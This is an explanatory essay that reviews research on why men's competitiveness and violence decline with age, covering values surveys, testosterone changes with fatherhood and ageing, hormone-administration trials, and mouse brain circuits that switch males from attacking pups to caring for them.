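These contests differ from competition for status in everyday life. In Mayr's study nobody else saw who had won, and in the standard design a participant competes against somebody's past score, so winning takes nothing from the other person. Rank depends on what others think, but a private arithmetic contest offers the winner money and no reputation. How much a man enjoys such a contest at 50 need not match how much he cares about his standing.

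### Personality and values

Mayr's team cited a meta-analysis in which the trait of social dominance rises until people reach their fifties, and suggested that this rise might explain the result at the mall. Despite its name, the trait mostly means assertiveness and social confidence, which help a man to chair a meeting as much as to threaten a rival. The rise is evidence against men withdrawing from the pursuit of rank, but it doesn't indicate how willing they are to use force.

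Agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, rises too late to explain why a man is less violent at 35 than he was at 20. In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 samples of people whom researchers had followed over time, and found that agreeableness rose clearly only late in life.

Surveys of values give more support to the idea that the drive for status weakens with age. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes power, which covers social status and control over people and resources, from achievement, which means showing competence by the standards of one's society. In European surveys, older people put less weight on both than younger people did, and the difference was larger for achievement. This counts against the idea that men simply exchange dominance for prestige, because achievement is closer to prestige than power is and should therefore decline less.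 However, an established man may no longer feel a need to prove his competence. The surveys also compare different generations, so the differences may not be due to aging.

### Leaders and executives

In 2005 the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam compared national leaders' ages with their countries' military disputes over more than a century. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them, the opposite of what we would expect if the appetite for confrontation faded with age. But in personalist regimes, where one ruler holds most of the power, younger leaders were more likely to do both.

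The exception may be more informative than the general pattern, because a ruler's temperament should matter most where nobody can overrule him. Elsewhere, parties, parliaments and generals influence the decision, and a country that expects trouble may choose an older and more experienced leader. National leaders are also a poor sample of ageing men. Anybody who wins high office at 65 has kept his ambition for forty years, and men who lost theirs don't appear in the data. A leader who sends ships to a disputed coast is mostly risking other people's lives, so his behaviour is weak evidence of whether he would accept the danger of a street fight.

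Older chief executives are more cautious than younger ones. Soojin Yim reported in 2013 that a chief executive 20 years older than another was about 30 per cent less likely to announce an acquisition. Matthew Serfling found in 2014 that firms with older chief executives spent less on research and followed less risky policies overall. Yim argued that an acquisition tends to bring the chief executive a large and permanent rise in pay, which a younger one can collect for longer. On that view, older executives may want money and standing just as much but have fewer years to enjoy the gain. Boards may also pick older people to run steady businesses.

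### From dominance to prestige

In small-scale societies, men's influence often peaks well after their strength. The best-known case is the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Christopher von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan asked villagers to rank photographs of men by who would win a fight, who had influence and who was respected. Body size best predicted the fight rankings. Influence and respect depended more on skill, allies and generosity, which a man can keep building after his strength declines.

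This fits Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige, since a man of 50 has had longer to learn skills worth copying. It also suggests that prestige could serve parenting as well as mating. In a later study, the same three researchers found that the best fighters and the most influential men both had more children within marriage than other men their age, but only the influential men lost fewer of those children. A father who seeks influence may therefore be helping to keep his family alive. It is uncertain whether influence itself is the cause, though, because an unusually capable man might both earn influence and feed his children well.

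Men can also gain rank without striving for it. An older Tsimane man may gain influence because he knows more than his neighbours and has grown-up sons to back him. So the later peak shows that men have good reason to change their methods with age, but not that they want rank as much as before.

Two other findings make a shift from dominance to prestige more plausible. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (2025) reports that people become less inclined with age to assume that one person's gain must be another's loss. Dominance usually has a loser, but a man can earn respect for his boatbuilding without lowering anyone else's status, so someone who sees fewer situations as zero-sum has less reason to threaten people. *Life history strategies, prestige, and dominance* (2022) found that people who plan for the long term were more inclined to seek prestige. However, it compared different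 people rather than following the same people as they aged, and it found little direct evidence that a short-term outlook explains why people with unpredictable childhoods turn to dominance.

The case for a weaker drive rests mainly on questionnaires, which show a modest decline that differences between generations could partly explain. The competition experiments, the rise in assertiveness and the conduct of most national leaders all count against a large decline. A change in how men seek status would explain why violence falls so much faster than ambition. This explanation fits the Tsimane evidence well but not European achievement values, and most of its support is indirect. To show it directly, researchers would have to follow the same men from their twenties to their fifties and record both how each one tries to gain rank and how much he wants it. The closest study in Buser's review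 is a Dutch panel study in which people were asked twice, four years apart, how competitive they were. Their answers correlated at 0.58, so the more competitive people tended to remain so, but a correlation can't show whether everyone had become less competitive.

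## Does testosterone fall with fatherhood and age?

Testosterone probably falls when men become fathers, but most evidence suggests a much smaller drop than the best-known study reported. Having a partner seems to affect testosterone at least as much as having a child. In rich countries, testosterone also falls with age, by roughly 1 per cent a year from about 40, partly because of weight gain and illness. Testosterone can explain the decline in men's striving only if these falls are large enough and come at the right ages.

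### The Cebu study

Until 2011, most studies had compared fathers with other men at a single point in time. *Fatherhood, pairbonding and testosterone in the Philippines* was one such study, of 890 men aged about 21 in Cebu City. Fathers with partners had less testosterone than single men without children. As the researchers explained in Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone*, fatherhood might lower testosterone, or men with less testosterone might be more likely to become fathers.

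In *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males* (2011), the anthropologist Lee Gettler and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring the same 624 men twice. The men belonged to a health survey that had enrolled their mothers during pregnancy in 1983 and 1984. They gave saliva samples at an average age of 21.5 and again four and a half years later. Testosterone is usually highest in the morning, so each man gave one sample at bedtime and another as soon as he woke.

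Among men who were single and childless at the start, those with high waking testosterone were more likely to have a partner and a child by the second round. Low testosterone therefore did not make men in this sample more likely to become fathers. The new fathers' testosterone then fell by a median of 26 per cent in the morning and 34 per cent in the evening. Scientific American's *Fatherhood Lowers Testosterone, Keeps Dads at Home* reports that men who stayed single lost about 12 to 15 per cent, so a little under half of the fathers' fall might have happened anyway.

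Testosterone fell most in men whose babies were less than a month old, with a median drop of 49 per cent in the evening. This suggests that levels partly recover after the first weeks.

In one study, fathers who reported at least three hours of childcare a day had less testosterone than fathers who reported none. A man's testosterone at 21 did not predict how much care he gave at 26, so the researchers guessed that care lowers testosterone rather than the reverse. But they couldn't rule out that men whose testosterone fell furthest after the birth then became keener to help. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period*, a review, describes a study that fits this second explanation, in which fathers with lower testosterone two days after the birth reported doing more childcare about 16 weeks later.

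The evidence linking hours of care to lower testosterone is also weak. *Does Cosleeping Contribute to Lower Testosterone Levels in Fathers?* (Gettler, McKenna and colleagues, 2012) found no clear relationship between the two among 362 fathers from the same survey, after accounting for where the men slept, how many children they had and whether they had an infant. The Cebu team also measured 42 fathers before and after time with their children and found testosterone unchanged an hour later. If care does lower testosterone, the effect may take weeks to appear.

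The study's main comparison also can't separate the effect of having a child from that of gaining a partner, because the new fathers had done both and the men in the comparison group had done neither. Part of the fall may be the end of a temporary rise. Some of the future fathers were probably courting in 2005, and if courtship had raised their testosterone, it would have dropped once they settled down, with or without a baby.

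### Two meta-analyses

Two groups pooled the research in 2019 and reached different conclusions. Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues (2019), in *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone*, combined 114 results from 66 published and unpublished studies. They concluded that fathers have less testosterone than childless men and that partnered men have less than single men. They described the effects as robust but also found signs of selective reporting, meaning that results that support the theory are more likely to be published.

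Meijer, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg were more sceptical in *Challenging the challenge hypothesis on testosterone in fathers*. Twenty of their results, covering 4,150 men, compared fathers with childless men. On average, fathers' testosterone was 0.22 standard deviations lower (Hedges' g = 0.22).

A difference of 0.22 standard deviations is hard to see in individual men. About 59 per cent of fathers would fall below the average for childless men, compared with 50 per cent if fatherhood made no difference, and the two groups' distributions would overlap by 91 per cent. *Testosterone levels positively linked to muscle mass but not strength* analysed 2,330 American men aged 20 to 59, whose testosterone averaged 424 nanograms per decilitre of blood. The middle half had between about 298 and 518, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 160. The gap between fathers and childless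 men would therefore be a modest 35 nanograms per decilitre or so, about 8 per cent of the average.

An average drop of 0.22 standard deviations could mean that every father's testosterone falls a little or that a few men's falls a lot, and comparing averages can't distinguish between the two. Meijer and colleagues' claim that only about six of 100 men who become fathers will have lower testosterone as a result is therefore misleading, because such figures only count how many extra people cross a chosen threshold.

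The two groups reached similar estimates but different conclusions. Grebe's team put the correlation between fatherhood and lower testosterone at 0.15 to 0.19, which Meijer's team converted to a g of 0.30 to 0.40. Meijer's team found a g of 0.29 when they looked only at men with partners. The teams disagreed mainly about how to handle missing studies. Small studies that find no effect may never be published, and the early studies of fatherhood and testosterone were small. One that followed eight men through the birth of a child produced a g of 2.63, more than ten times the later average. Meijer's team used a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing and fills them in. It added seven, which shrank the effect to almost nothing. Grebe's team had rejected that method because in simulations it can produce worse estimates than no correction.

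Large studies are a better guide, since journals are likely to publish them whatever they find. Meijer's team pointed out that all six comparisons with more than 200 men had null or negative results. Weighted by size, their average g is only about 0.03. However, three of the six compared men without partners. The challenge hypothesis predicts little fall in testosterone for these fathers, since a father who doesn't live with the mother may see little of his child. In the largest comparison of partnered men, with 877 participants, g was 0.12, and among 123 partnered men in Cebu it was 0.13. But a study of 522 men found that fathers had more testosterone than childless men.

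A fair guess is therefore that having a child lowers a partnered man's testosterone by a g of about 0.12, or roughly 5 per cent of the average man's level, though the true effect could be zero.

Partnership has a larger effect. Grebe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between being single and having more testosterone, equivalent to a g of about 0.30. Age doesn't seem to explain this, because studies that adjusted for it found much the same difference as those that did not. But selective reporting probably inflates the correlation here too, since it was 0.18 in published results and 0.10 in unpublished ones. Only six of the team's 28 results on fatherhood clearly compared men with the same relationship status, so some of the effect attributed to fatherhood is probably due to having a partner.

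### Older children, and testosterone in hair

Most of this research concerned the first years of a child's life. Gettler and Sarah Hoegler Dennis extended it to older children in a 2025 paper, *U.S. men's testosterone (T), partnering, and residence with children*. They used blood samples from 4,903 men aged 20 to 60 in a national health survey, according to *Family life lowers men’s testosterone without causing medical deficiency* (Petrova, 2025). The laboratory measured testosterone by mass spectrometry, which is more precise than the methods in many earlier studies.

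Partnered men living with children aged 6 to 17 had less testosterone than partnered men living without children, and those with two or more children of that age had the lowest relative levels. Partnered men living with children aged five or under did not differ significantly from those living without children. We would expect the reverse from the Cebu results, with the lowest levels in fathers of the youngest children. Gettler and Hoegler Dennis suggest that older children bring new kinds of fathering, such as coaching and teaching. Men with less testosterone may also be more likely to stay with their families, which would make them a larger share of the fathers who still live with a child of 12. The survey measured each man once, so it can't separate these explanations.

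The survey also did not ask whether the men were the children's biological fathers. Including stepfathers would matter little if daily contact with children lowers testosterone, but it would blur the result if the drop comes from the birth of a man's own child. The differences were small, and men with partners or children were no more likely than others to fall below 300 nanograms per decilitre, a common threshold for diagnosing a deficiency.

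A single blood or saliva sample is a crude measure, because testosterone varies with the time of day and with what a man has just been doing. Hair gives a steadier measure. It takes up testosterone as it grows, about a centimetre a month, so the centimetre nearest the scalp reflects roughly the last month. Witte, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior*, measured testosterone in hair from 70 first-time fathers in Amsterdam whose babies were on average nearly seven months old. Testosterone did not predict how boisterously the men played with their babies or how quickly they shielded them from a sudden loud noise. Fathers with less testosterone did respond more sensitively to their babies, but the researchers had not planned that test, so the finding needs repeating.

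This study had no childless men and sampled each father's hair only once, so it doesn't show whether fatherhood lowers testosterone. A researcher could find out by collecting hair repeatedly from couples, starting while they are trying for a baby and ending a year after the birth. Men who had not yet conceived would be the comparison group, so all the men compared would have partners.

### Sleep, weight and exercise

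New fathers sleep badly, often put on weight and may exercise less. Each of these could lower testosterone without any evolved response to children.

Lost sleep is the most obvious possible cause of the drop in the first weeks of fatherhood, when the Cebu men's testosterone fell most. Live Science's *Dads Who Co-Sleep With Kids Show Dip in Testosterone* cites research at the University of Chicago in which men who slept five hours a night instead of eight had less testosterone. In laboratory studies, waking men every 20 minutes through the night also reduced their testosterone production.

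In Cebu, 334 of the 362 fathers slept on the same bed or mat as their children, and only 17 slept in a separate room. Those who shared had 19 per cent less evening testosterone than those who slept apart. Gettler and colleagues attributed this to closeness to the child, noting that both groups reported sleeping similarly long and well. But mothers who share a bed with a baby wake briefly more often than mothers who sleep alone, and a man might not remember waking briefly. The comparison over time is weaker still, because only nine of the men who became fathers during the study slept apart from their children.

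The American survey provides some evidence that lost sleep isn't the main cause. Men with children under six presumably lose the most sleep, yet they had no significant extra reduction in testosterone. Gettler and Hoegler Dennis also adjusted for sleep habits, although people report their own sleep imprecisely.

Weight is harder to rule out, because fat tissue converts testosterone to oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, and low testosterone also makes it easier to gain fat. In *Adiposity, CVD risk factors and testosterone* (2017), Gettler, Sarma and colleagues studied 875 American men aged 20 to 40. Partnered men living with children had 0.28 standard deviations more abdominal fat than men who had never married and had no children at home. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for testosterone. They interpreted this as a sign that fathers' lower testosterone helps to make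 them fatter.

The same figures could support the opposite interpretation. In that sample, each additional standard deviation of abdominal fat was associated with 0.46 standard deviations less testosterone. If fat caused all of that association, the fathers' extra 0.28 standard deviations of fat would lower their testosterone by about 0.13 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.46). This is as large as the difference between partnered men with and without children in the bigger studies. It is an upper limit, since some of the association must come from low testosterone increasing fat. In the 2025 study, which included the men from this sample, fathers of older children still had less testosterone after an adjustment for waist size.

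Exercise looks less important. More active men had somewhat more testosterone, but fathers with partners did not exercise significantly less than single childless men. Gettler and colleagues cautioned against giving this result much weight because the survey measured exercise and sleep only roughly. Evidence from places where few people are overweight would help. Gettler and colleagues cite a study of Polish farmers in which married men and fathers had more body fat and less testosterone than other men, but the difference in testosterone did not explain the difference in fat.

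### Ageing

The best-known figures on ageing come from the Massachusetts Male Aging Study, which began in the 1980s with men aged 40 to 70. Henry Feldman and colleagues reported in 2002 that total testosterone fell by 1.6 per cent a year in men followed over time. Across men of different ages at the start of the study, it was only 0.8 per cent lower for each year of age. Between the ages of 40 and 60, a man's testosterone would fall by about 28 per cent at the first rate and about 15 per cent at the second. The 5 per cent drop that a child might cause in a partnered man equals three to six years of ageing at these rates.

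The two rates could differ because later generations have less testosterone at every age. As with arrests, comparing age groups at a single time would then misstate the change within each man, in this case understating it. Several studies have reported this generational decline, but *Understanding the Secular Decline in Testosterone* cites an American comparison of samples from 1988–1991 and 1999–2004 that found no significant change in total testosterone. The men Feldman's team followed may also have lost testosterone faster because their health worsened during the study.

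In Feldman's study, men who were free of chronic illness, obesity, heavy drinking and prescription drugs had 10 to 15 per cent more of several male hormones than the other men. But both groups' levels fell at about the same rate over time, which suggests that age lowers them independently of health.

Thomas Travison and colleagues used the same study in 2007 to compare the effects of ageing with those of other changes in men's lives. Gaining four or five points of body mass index (about 12 to 15 kilograms for a man of average height) was associated with as large a fall in testosterone as ten years of ageing, and so was losing a wife. The finding about widowers doesn't fit a simple version of the challenge hypothesis, under which a man's testosterone should rise when he becomes single again. In older widowers, grief, illness and poor diet may lower testosterone by more than any such rise.

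In a 2012 Australian study, Gideon Sartorius and colleagues took repeated blood samples from men over 40 who reported very good or excellent health, and found that the older men had as much testosterone as the younger ones. However, men still in excellent health at 75 are unusual, and they may have had more testosterone than their contemporaries all along. Together, these studies suggest that illness and obesity explain a good part of the average man's decline, but probably not all of it. Both also affect men well before old age. Mark Peterson, who led a study described in the University of Michigan's *Low total testosterone in men widespread, linked to chronic disease*, says that obesity and inactivity are lowering testosterone in men of 40 and younger.

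Testosterone declines more slowly with age than men's violence does. Australian men's homicide rate nearly halves from ages 18–24 to ages 35–49. At a decline of about 1 per cent a year, testosterone would fall by only a fifth over that interval, so it could explain the drop in killing only if small changes in testosterone had large effects on behaviour.

### Foragers and farmers

Testosterone declines more steeply with age in some populations than in others. In *Population variation in age-related decline in male salivary testosterone* (2002), Peter Ellison and colleagues compared saliva samples from men in the United States with samples from men in farming, herding or foraging communities in Congo, Nepal and Paraguay. Among young men, Americans had the most testosterone and the Aché of Paraguay had the least, but the populations differed much less among men over 45. The American decline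 was therefore steep mainly because it started from a high level.

Plentiful food and fewer infections are the most likely reasons for that high start. Testosterone builds muscle, which takes energy to maintain, and it suppresses some immune defences, so a hungry or sick man does better with less of it. Gettler and colleagues point out that among the Ariaal, Kenyan herders who are often short of food, thinner men have less testosterone. In the United States, by contrast, fatter men have less. The body also reduces testosterone production during an acute infection.

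Later work supports this explanation. In 2012 Benjamin Trumble and colleagues reported that Tsimane men, who have many infections and work hard for their food, had about a third less testosterone than American men of the same age. In 2018 Kesson Magid and colleagues found that Bangladeshi men who had moved to Britain as children had more testosterone than men who had grown up in Bangladesh. Childhood conditions may therefore help set a man's level for life, which would make ancestry a less likely cause of the differences. Weight gain probably steepens the decline further in rich countries by lowering testosterone in middle age.

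Social conditions may also affect testosterone. *Do evolutionary life-history trade-offs influence prostate cancer risk?* describes research on American veterans by Allan Mazur, who found a difference in testosterone between young Black and White men who had not completed high school, but not between college-educated Black and White men. Mazur attributed the difference to frequent challenges among young men in poor inner-city neighbourhoods. We can't tell from his data whether the challenges came first, but the data are consistent with testosterone responding to rivalry.

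If falling testosterone makes men more cautious, their appetite for risk should decline less with age in places where their testosterone falls less. Mata and colleagues found a smaller decline in countries with more hardship, which fits this prediction. But appetite for risk was also greater overall in those countries, whereas lower testosterone in young men would lead us to expect less of it.

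## Does lower testosterone make men less competitive?

Lower testosterone probably makes men only slightly less competitive, if at all. In the largest experiment, men who had just taken testosterone were no keener to compete or take risks than men who had taken a placebo. Trials that raised or lowered testosterone for weeks have mostly found small or inconsistent effects on anger and aggression. The fall in testosterone as men age and become fathers may therefore cause little of the change in their behaviour.

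### The 1,000-man trial

Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 in Canada a nasal gel containing either 11 milligrams of testosterone or a placebo. Half the men got each, and neither they nor the staff knew who had received which. The dose typically raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80 per cent, a far bigger change than the drop of 5 per cent or so that having a child might cause. Half an hour later, the men began playing games and making choices for real money.

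In one task, the men chose whether to compete for their pay, much as in Mayr's shopping-mall experiment. Other tasks measured risk-taking, fairness, trust and generosity. Testosterone had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes. Men who took it chose to compete 1.9 percentage points more often, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 points less often to 8 points more often, so a small effect is still possible. For the eight outcomes that compared the two groups directly, the trial gives strong evidence against effects in the expected direction larger than 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the outcome.

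One game tested status seeking more directly by letting men give up money for a charity. Costly generosity can impress people, so if testosterone makes men seek status, it should make them less put off when each dollar they give up buys less for the charity. Testosterone didn't have this effect, but the men chose at isolated computers, where they had little chance to impress anyone.

The men's natural testosterone levels didn't reliably predict their choices either. After removing extreme readings, Dreber and colleagues found a hint that men with more testosterone were more willing to compete, but they had not planned that analysis and gave it little weight.

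Testosterone might also push men into contests by making them overconfident. In *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*, Knight, Nave and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same 1,000 men. The men answered seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, then guessed how many they had got right. Those on testosterone scored slightly higher (3.01 against 2.86, a difference that could easily be chance) but guessed lower, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A man deciding whether to compete must also judge his rivals, not only himself. Dolan (2026), in *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn’t make men overconfident*, reports that both groups overrated themselves relative to the average participant, and that testosterone did not significantly change how much they did so.

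### Why earlier experiments found more

Smaller experiments had suggested that testosterone changes social behaviour substantially. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) found that 25 men offered strangers 27 per cent less money after testosterone than after a placebo. A later study of women found the reverse, and the 1,000-man trial found neither effect. According to Dreber and colleagues, the earlier experiments that reported significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants. Many also measured several behaviours without first publishing a detailed analysis plan. With enough outcomes and subgroups to choose from, even honest researchers can find an effect by chance.

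*Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) reported that testosterone made men favour products associated with high status. The 1,000-man trial had no comparable task, so it doesn't overturn this result, which still needs a large replication. Wanting an expensive watch may be closer to status striving than wanting to win a private contest.

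Half an hour might be too short for testosterone to affect behaviour. *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* (Nadler, Wibral and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, designed independently in Europe and the United States, that tested 91 and 242 men about four hours or a day after a dose. The estimated effects on willingness to compete, confidence and risk-taking were weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so waiting longer doesn't seem to reveal a large effect.

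### Testosterone and aggression

A man's choices in a money game may be a poor guide to whether he will hit someone. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020) combined three kinds of study on aggression itself. Studies of the first kind compared people's usual testosterone levels with their aggression, and the correlation was 0.054 overall and 0.071 in men. At 0.071, testosterone would account for only about half of one per cent of the variation in men's aggression. The link was stronger in samples that included criminal offenders.

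The correlation with aggression was stronger for short-term changes in testosterone (0.108 overall and 0.162 in men) than for usual levels. This fits the challenge hypothesis, but the difference was not statistically significant. The studies of men also had only 47 participants on average, and one correction for missing studies reduced the correlation in men to 0.120.

These correlations don't show that testosterone causes aggression. A provocation might raise a man's testosterone and separately make him hit back. Winning can also affect testosterone. Longman and colleagues note that it generally rises in winners relative to losers, in chess as well as in wrestling, although several studies have found no difference. So a man who stops competing might have less testosterone partly because he no longer wins contests.

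Experiments that gave people testosterone avoid this problem. Across them, Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of 0.046 between treatment and aggression, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.108. The true effect could be zero or as large as the correlation with men's usual levels, so the experiments rule out a strong effect of testosterone but not a weak one.

Even if testosterone's average effect is small, its effect could be larger in some men. In two experiments that Geniole and colleagues describe, testosterone increased aggression only among relatively impulsive men, and other work suggests a stronger effect in men who score high on dominance. If so, testosterone might matter most in the men who commit much of the violence. But Geniole and colleagues call for independent replication in large samples, and the 1,000-man trial found no sign that a dominant personality strengthened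 testosterone's effect on willingness to compete.

### Weeks of higher or lower testosterone

Longer trials resemble ageing more closely than single-dose trials do, because a single dose raises testosterone for only a few hours, while ageing lowers it over decades. Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues (2021), in *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, combined 12 randomized trials of testosterone and related steroids. After they excluded one trial in which the placebo group reported more anger, treated men rated themselves 0.17 standard deviations more aggressive. Observers' ratings showed no reliable effect, and neither did the analyses limited to high doses or to treatment lasting from three days to 14 weeks.

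Some of those trials used very large doses. In one, ten weeks of weekly injections raised men's testosterone almost fivefold without a detectable effect on anger, though only 40 men took part. In another, similar doses made men more aggressive in a laboratory game but not on a questionnaire. Studies of more ordinary treatment had similar results. *Treatment of Men for “Low Testosterone”*, a systematic review, found no effect on personality, well-being or mood in 17 of 29 studies, while five reported more anger, aggression or hostility. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* notes that men on replacement therapy and their partners reported no increase in the men's aggression.

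Experiments that raise testosterone above normal may still not show what happens when it falls. If men need only a certain amount to stay competitive, adding more would do nothing, but taking some away could make them less competitive. Experiments that suppress testosterone test this possibility. In *The effects of pharmacologically induced hypogonadism on mood in healthy men* (2004), 31 men took a drug that shut down their own testosterone production for three months. They received replacement testosterone for one month and a placebo for another. Of the symptoms measured, only hot flushes, libido and a feeling of being emotionally charged differed significantly between conditions.

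The effect on libido suggests that very low testosterone could reduce mating effort, since a man with less sexual desire has less reason to pursue partners. It doesn't show that he would care less about rank, which the study did not measure. Ageing and fatherhood also usually lower testosterone far less than the drug did.

An earlier study, *Effects on behavior of modulation of gonadal function in men* (1994), found more of an effect. When researchers suppressed testosterone in eight men, outward-directed aggression fell in all eight, although their control of anger did not change. Eight men are too few to settle whether deep suppression has an effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that it has none.

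*Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood* (Lieberman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing whether several weeks of lower testosterone make men less competitive. The researchers kept 50 young men on hard exercise and too little food for 28 days, which lowers testosterone. Each week, 24 received a testosterone injection meant to keep their levels near normal, and 26 received a placebo. The testosterone injections had no consistent effect on aggression, risk-taking or competition. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, and hunger and exhaustion may have mattered more than the hormone.

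Studies of patients cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* lists fatigue, depression, irritability and loss of vigour among the changes in men whose treatment blocks testosterone. Such a man might avoid contests because he is ill and tired rather than because he has settled down. *A systematic review of psychosocial functioning changes after gender-affirming hormone therapy* reports mixed effects on anger in transgender people taking feminizing hormones, which normally lower testosterone. The highest-quality study found no difference, while smaller and older studies found that people angered more readily after three months. The increase is the opposite of what we would expect if losing testosterone made people calmer.

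### Genes, birth and puberty

Genetic studies can test the effects of lifelong differences in testosterone. People inherit variants that slightly raise or lower it, and their later jobs and habits can't change those variants. If testosterone makes men seek and win status, men with variants that raise it should on average have higher status. This method, called Mendelian randomization, can mislead if the variants also affect behaviour in some other way.

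*Testosterone and socioeconomic position* (Harrison, Davies and colleagues, 2021) applied the genetic method to 148,248 British men with an average age of 57. In an ordinary comparison, each additional standard deviation of testosterone was associated with £851 more annual household income. The genetic estimate was £31 less, with a confidence interval from £1,147 less to £1,086 more. That interval includes £851, so the method doesn't rule out the ordinary result, but even the upper limit is only about 2 per cent of the men's average household income. The genetic estimate for holding a skilled job was also close to zero, and there was little evidence that testosterone made men more likely to call themselves risk-takers.

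However, income and job status measure success, and a man can strive for rank and fail. The yes-or-no question about risk was also crude, and the method can't separate the effect of testosterone at 20 from its effect at 50.

In the same data, men with more testosterone were less likely to live with a partner, by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation, but men with genetic variants that raise testosterone were not. This suggests that low testosterone doesn't make men settle down. It fits the Cebu finding that testosterone fell after men found partners, although poor health or some other influence could also explain the difference between the measured and genetic results.

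Testosterone might affect competitiveness mainly early in life, by shaping the brain before birth or at puberty. *Do sex hormones at birth predict later-life economic preferences?* (van Leeuwen, Smeets and colleagues, 2020) compared testosterone in Australians' umbilical cord blood with their choices at ages 25 to 27. Among 205 people, each additional standard deviation of testosterone at birth went with a 9-percentage-point lower chance of choosing to compete, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is probably a chance finding, since they tested 32 combinations of hormone and preference without correcting for the number of tests. Cord blood also reflects hormone levels only in late pregnancy, so the study can't rule out an earlier effect.

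The evidence has a larger gap at puberty, because researchers can't ethically raise or lower healthy boys' testosterone to see how it affects them as men. A testosterone surge at 13 could help build brain circuits that make a man care about rivals, and those circuits might keep working when his testosterone later falls. In that case, testosterone would help explain why young men compete, but not why older men compete less.

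### How much of the decline could testosterone explain?

Men's testosterone falls by about a fifth between their early twenties and early forties, which equals 0.53 standard deviations in the American figures. If the whole correlation of 0.071 between men's testosterone and aggression were causal, this fall would lower the average man's aggression by roughly 0.04 standard deviations (0.53 × 0.071).

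A small change in an average has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. If aggression follows a bell curve and only men more than three standard deviations above the young men's average are likely to kill, the fall in testosterone would reduce the number of such men by about 12 per cent. Imprecise hormone measurements probably weaken the observed correlation between testosterone and aggression, and doubling that correlation would raise the reduction to about 22 per cent. In Australia, the male homicide rate falls by 45 per cent over roughly the same ages. Among new fathers whose testosterone drops by 0.12 standard deviations, the original correlation would reduce the number above the threshold by only about 3 per cent.

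The calculation leaves out responses to real rivals, which are central to the challenge hypothesis. Longman and colleagues devised a contest that could help test these responses. They matched pairs of student rowers by ability, hid the rowing machines' displays and chose at random which man would appear to win. Researchers could run the same race after suppressing the men's testosterone to see whether the apparent winners were still as keen to race again.

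On present evidence, adult testosterone levels have only a weak effect on men's competitiveness. A programmer who gave a machine simulated testosterone and lowered it with age would probably reproduce little of the decline in status striving. If testosterone matters mainly because of the brain circuits it builds at puberty, the programmer would have to copy those finished circuits, and lowering the hormone afterwards might not make them less active.

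## How does a male brain switch from aggression to care?

Mating causes male mice to stop attacking newborn pups and start caring for them within about three weeks, around the time their own young are born. This change doesn't depend on a fall in testosterone. Researchers have identified many of the brain cells involved, and by altering them they can make a male that kills pups care for them without mating. These findings show how a brain could switch from aggression to care, but they don't show how men's brains do it, because nobody has found the same circuit in men and killing pups is different from competing with rivals.

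### From killing pups to caring for them

*Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024) gives two reasons why killing another male's pups might have evolved. It may leave more food for the killer's own future young, and it ends the nursing that suppresses the mother's reproductive cycle, so she can conceive again sooner. But a male that kept killing pups after his own were born would destroy his own offspring and lose these benefits.

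*Genetic Mediation of Infanticide and Parental Behavior* (Perrigo, Belvin and colleagues, 1993) describes the usual test of how a male mouse responds to pups. The researchers put a pup at the far end of the male's cage, inside a protective wire-mesh tube where possible. Some males lunged at the pup and bit, some carried it to the nest and groomed it, and a few ignored it. About half of virgin males from the CF-1 laboratory strain killed pups, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of males descended from wild mice.

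Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, tracked how males of another strain treated pups after mating. Males tested in the first two days after mating, or after 10 to 12 days, attacked pups. At 17 to 20 days, just before the birth, none attacked and half gave care. By 25 to 27 days, all of them gave care.

Perrigo and colleagues report that relatedness makes no detectable difference to how a male treats a pup, so fathers don't seem to recognise their own young. A father avoids killing his own offspring by sparing all pups at the right time.

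### The circuit

The signal to attack begins in the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects pheromones. A male attacks only when he detects both a pup's pheromones and its shape, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026). The signal passes through a relay behind the nose to the medial amygdala. When researchers activated one group of inhibitory cells there, male mice attacked pups but females did not.

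Wu and colleagues tested 11 virgin males that lacked a gene the vomeronasal organ needs. These males attacked much less than normal virgins, and many cared for pups as fathers do. A virgin male's brain therefore contains a working circuit for care, which pheromone signals normally suppress. Fathers may reach a similar state naturally, since Bales and colleagues report that contact with pups activates the vomeronasal organ in virgin males but not in fathers.

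Several groups of cells outside the amygdala also promote attack. Miyamichi describes one in the rhomboid nucleus, a small region near the hypothalamus, whose activity closely tracks a male's readiness to kill. Virgin males with damage there tend not to attack. Another group, in the hypothalamus, contains the molecule urocortin-3 and becomes active during attacks. It receives signals about both stress and pheromones.

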